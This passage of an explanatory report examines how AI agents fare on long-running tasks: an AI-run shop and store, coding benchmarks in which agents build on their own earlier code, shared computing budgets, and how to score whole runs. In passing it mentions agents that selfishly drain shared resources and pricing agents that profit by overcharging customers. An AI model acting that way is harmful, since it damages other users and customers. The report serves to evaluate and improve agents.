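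The two agents were also ready to sign a contract that could have cost the shop money months later. An employee asked to lock in a January price for a large amount of onions. Seymour drafted terms under which the shop would pay the difference on 400 pounds if the price rose above $0.65 a pound. At $0.80, the top of the price range Seymour had found, the shop would have owed $60. Neither agent objected, but Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

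That rescue makes the shop a poor guide to what an unsupervised agent would do. People had to approve Claudius's purchases and helped it out of several other difficulties, so some bad decisions never had their full effect. The simulations could be too harsh because they have no such helpers, and too lenient because they lack customers as inventive as Anthropic's staff.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. At one of these, Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna hired employees but had trouble with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders considered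 unlikely. The excess orders included candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

In SMB Bench, by contrast, agents consistently bought too little. A simulation may therefore correctly predict that agents will misjudge order sizes, but be wrong about whether they will order too much or too little. The evidence about Luna comes from press reports on a single shop in its first weeks, so we can't tell how often such mistakes occur or why Luna made them.

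### Programmers that inherit their own code

Software allows a more precise test of foresight. A coding agent's changes stay in the program and can help or hinder its later work, and the agent has no rivals whose behaviour could justify a bad decision.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and has to extend its earlier program without any record of its earlier conversation. In one problem, it builds a tool that searches Python files. Later it must add JavaScript and C++, then a more sophisticated kind of search, and finally three more languages. An agent that built the first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it. The agent can't know what the next requirement will be, so foresight here means leaving room for likely changes.

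No agent completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed all the tests for the new requirements at 28.1%, so in nearly half of those cases the program failed an earlier requirement. Newer models have barely improved on the 14.8%. The highest share on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, is GPT-6 Astra's 16.3%.

The code also became more tangled. Orlanski and colleagues measured this with what they call structural erosion. Each function, a named block of code, gets a weight:

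weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's complexity is the number of independent paths through it, and its weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones together weigh 10 × 4 × 5 = 200, so erosion is 0.5. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written projects.

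The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, while success rates fell. But this doesn't show that poor early choices made later work harder, because the later requirements may have been harder anyway. One of the experiments suggests that tangled code was not the main obstacle. An instruction to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, yet the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If tangled code had been the main obstacle, we would expect cleaner code to have raised that share, though the instruction may also have distracted the model.

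Researchers need to run the same task from two starting points to tell whether an agent fails because the task is hard or because the code it inherited is bad. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 98 development tasks from seven real projects. Agents scored above 80% when they started each task from the project's official code, but no higher than 38% when they built on their own code. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1% on scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. The agents kept adding new features successfully but increasingly broke old ones.

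The size of the fall depends partly on the scoring. Deng and colleagues combine recall, the share of required new tests that the agent gets to pass, with precision, which is roughly the share of changed test results that are improvements:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent gets 16 of 20 new tests to pass and breaks nothing, it scores 89%. If it also breaks 48 of the existing tests, fewer than 1% of the roughly 6,200 in an average task, it scores 39%. A bug that the agent leaves in place can also lower its scores on later tasks. The score is the same whether a broken function is trivial or disastrous for the user.

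Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, looked for the cause of the damage. They took 100 sequences of three small changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempted the second and third changes twice, once from the developers' code and once from their own. The table splits the 1,996 pairs by whether the agent's own code still passed the tests for its earlier tasks:

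| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

The 1.9% partly reflects how success is defined, since an agent that starts with a failing test must repair it to count as successful. The last column is a fairer comparison. Agents did worse on the new task itself when they inherited a failure, but otherwise did about as well as when they started from the developers' code. Given the statistical uncertainty, starting from an agent's working code might still lower performance by up to 4 points.

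Early choices made later work harder, mainly because the agents never fixed their mistakes. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads text from a string. Its function split the text into lines but lost the line endings, so it failed the hidden tests. In the next task, the agent found this function and copied the mistake. The same agent solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

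The code was already wrong when the agent wrote it, so this is not quite short-sightedness. The agent saw no failing test. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests for all earlier tasks before declaring a change finished. The experiment hid those tests, but in real projects an agent can often run them and would learn of the damage within minutes.

A better example of short-sightedness comes from a program that schedules recurring jobs. The agent was asked to make it work with Python 3 and fixed only the lines that caused the immediate problem, while the developer added a definition that covered the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. By the third task, newer code in the file relied on the developer's definition, and the agent's version, which lacked it, failed 8 of 10 tests. But the developers also wrote the newer code and relied on their own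 definition, so the agent could hardly have foreseen this particular failure.

Pan and colleagues' sequences are also too short to rule out deeper problems. The developers' version of a typical change was only 17 lines long, and a design that can handle two small additions may fail after twenty large ones.

### Shared computing capacity

Agents at one company may share a limit on requests per minute, a set of processors or a monthly budget. These are common-pool resources, but the simulations used fish, grass, clean water, electricity and apples. Any conclusion about computing drawn from them is therefore an inference, and it depends on how the resource refills.

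A service with an ordinary rate limit recovers from overuse much more easily than a lake does. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a minute and five agents each send 24. The service falls behind by 20 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 200 requests are waiting. If the agents then cut back to 16 each, the queue clears in another ten minutes. Overuse delays everybody but doesn't reduce how much the service can handle later. The shared electricity reserve that agents drained refilled more slowly as it emptied, so we can't assume they would do comparable damage here.

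Automatic retries could make the problem more like the lake. If agents immediately resend the extra requests that the service rejects, the service uses some of its capacity on rejecting them. It then completes fewer requests, which leads to more retries. Agents that run on the same model may also react the same way at the same moment. Anthropic raises a similar concern about businesses run by agents, where problems could cascade if similar models tend to go wrong for similar reasons.

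A monthly budget doesn't grow and has a known end date, so selfish agents have the same reason to spend it early as fishers who know which month is their last. Urgent work at the end of the month may then go unfunded.

The remedy is easier to apply here than at the lake, because software already meters every request. An administrator can give each of five agents a fifth of the budget or of the requests per minute, so the agents don't have to predict each other. If capacity falls, the administrator must lower the limits, just as the safe catch shrinks when there are fewer fish.

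### Scoring the whole run

A reviewer who grades an agent's replies one at a time can miss a collapse. In the earlier example, the lake's fish stock collapsed in the fourth month, after a single greedy catch. Yet 19 of the fishers' 20 requests were for 10 tons, which looks responsible. A reviewer who recalculated the safe catch every month would pass only 4 of the 20. But that requires knowing how the fish population grows, and in real use the reviewer may know no more about the resource than the agent does.

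We can detect the failure without this knowledge by looking at the outcome of the whole run. To judge how bad it is, we can score the result on a scale from what a simple strategy achieves to what a good one achieves, as STOCKTAKE does. If emptying the lake at once (20 tons each) counts as 0 and steady restraint (120 tons each) counts as 1, the fishers in the example, who average 36 tons, score 0.16.

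The good strategy an agent is compared with must use only information the agent could have had. SMB Bench's solver had information about the future, so doing worse than the solver doesn't prove that an agent made a mistake. Doing worse than a fixed buying rule is much stronger evidence that it did. For coding agents, Pan and colleagues' comparison works well because the same agent attempts the same task starting from code that is known to work.

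As in SMB Bench, an evaluation of an agent should also include what the agent leaves behind, such as fish in the lake, customers who still order, and software that still passes its old tests. It should include effects on people outside the run too, since pricing agents can earn high profits by overcharging customers.

However, one successful run is weak evidence. In the longest simulations at GovSim's river, the agents had about a 2.4% chance each month of making a mistake that ended the run. An agent with that risk would get through a 12-month test about three times in four, so it would take around ten tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Long tests are also expensive. Deng and colleagues put the cost of one full evaluation of a leading model on their benchmark at about $500.
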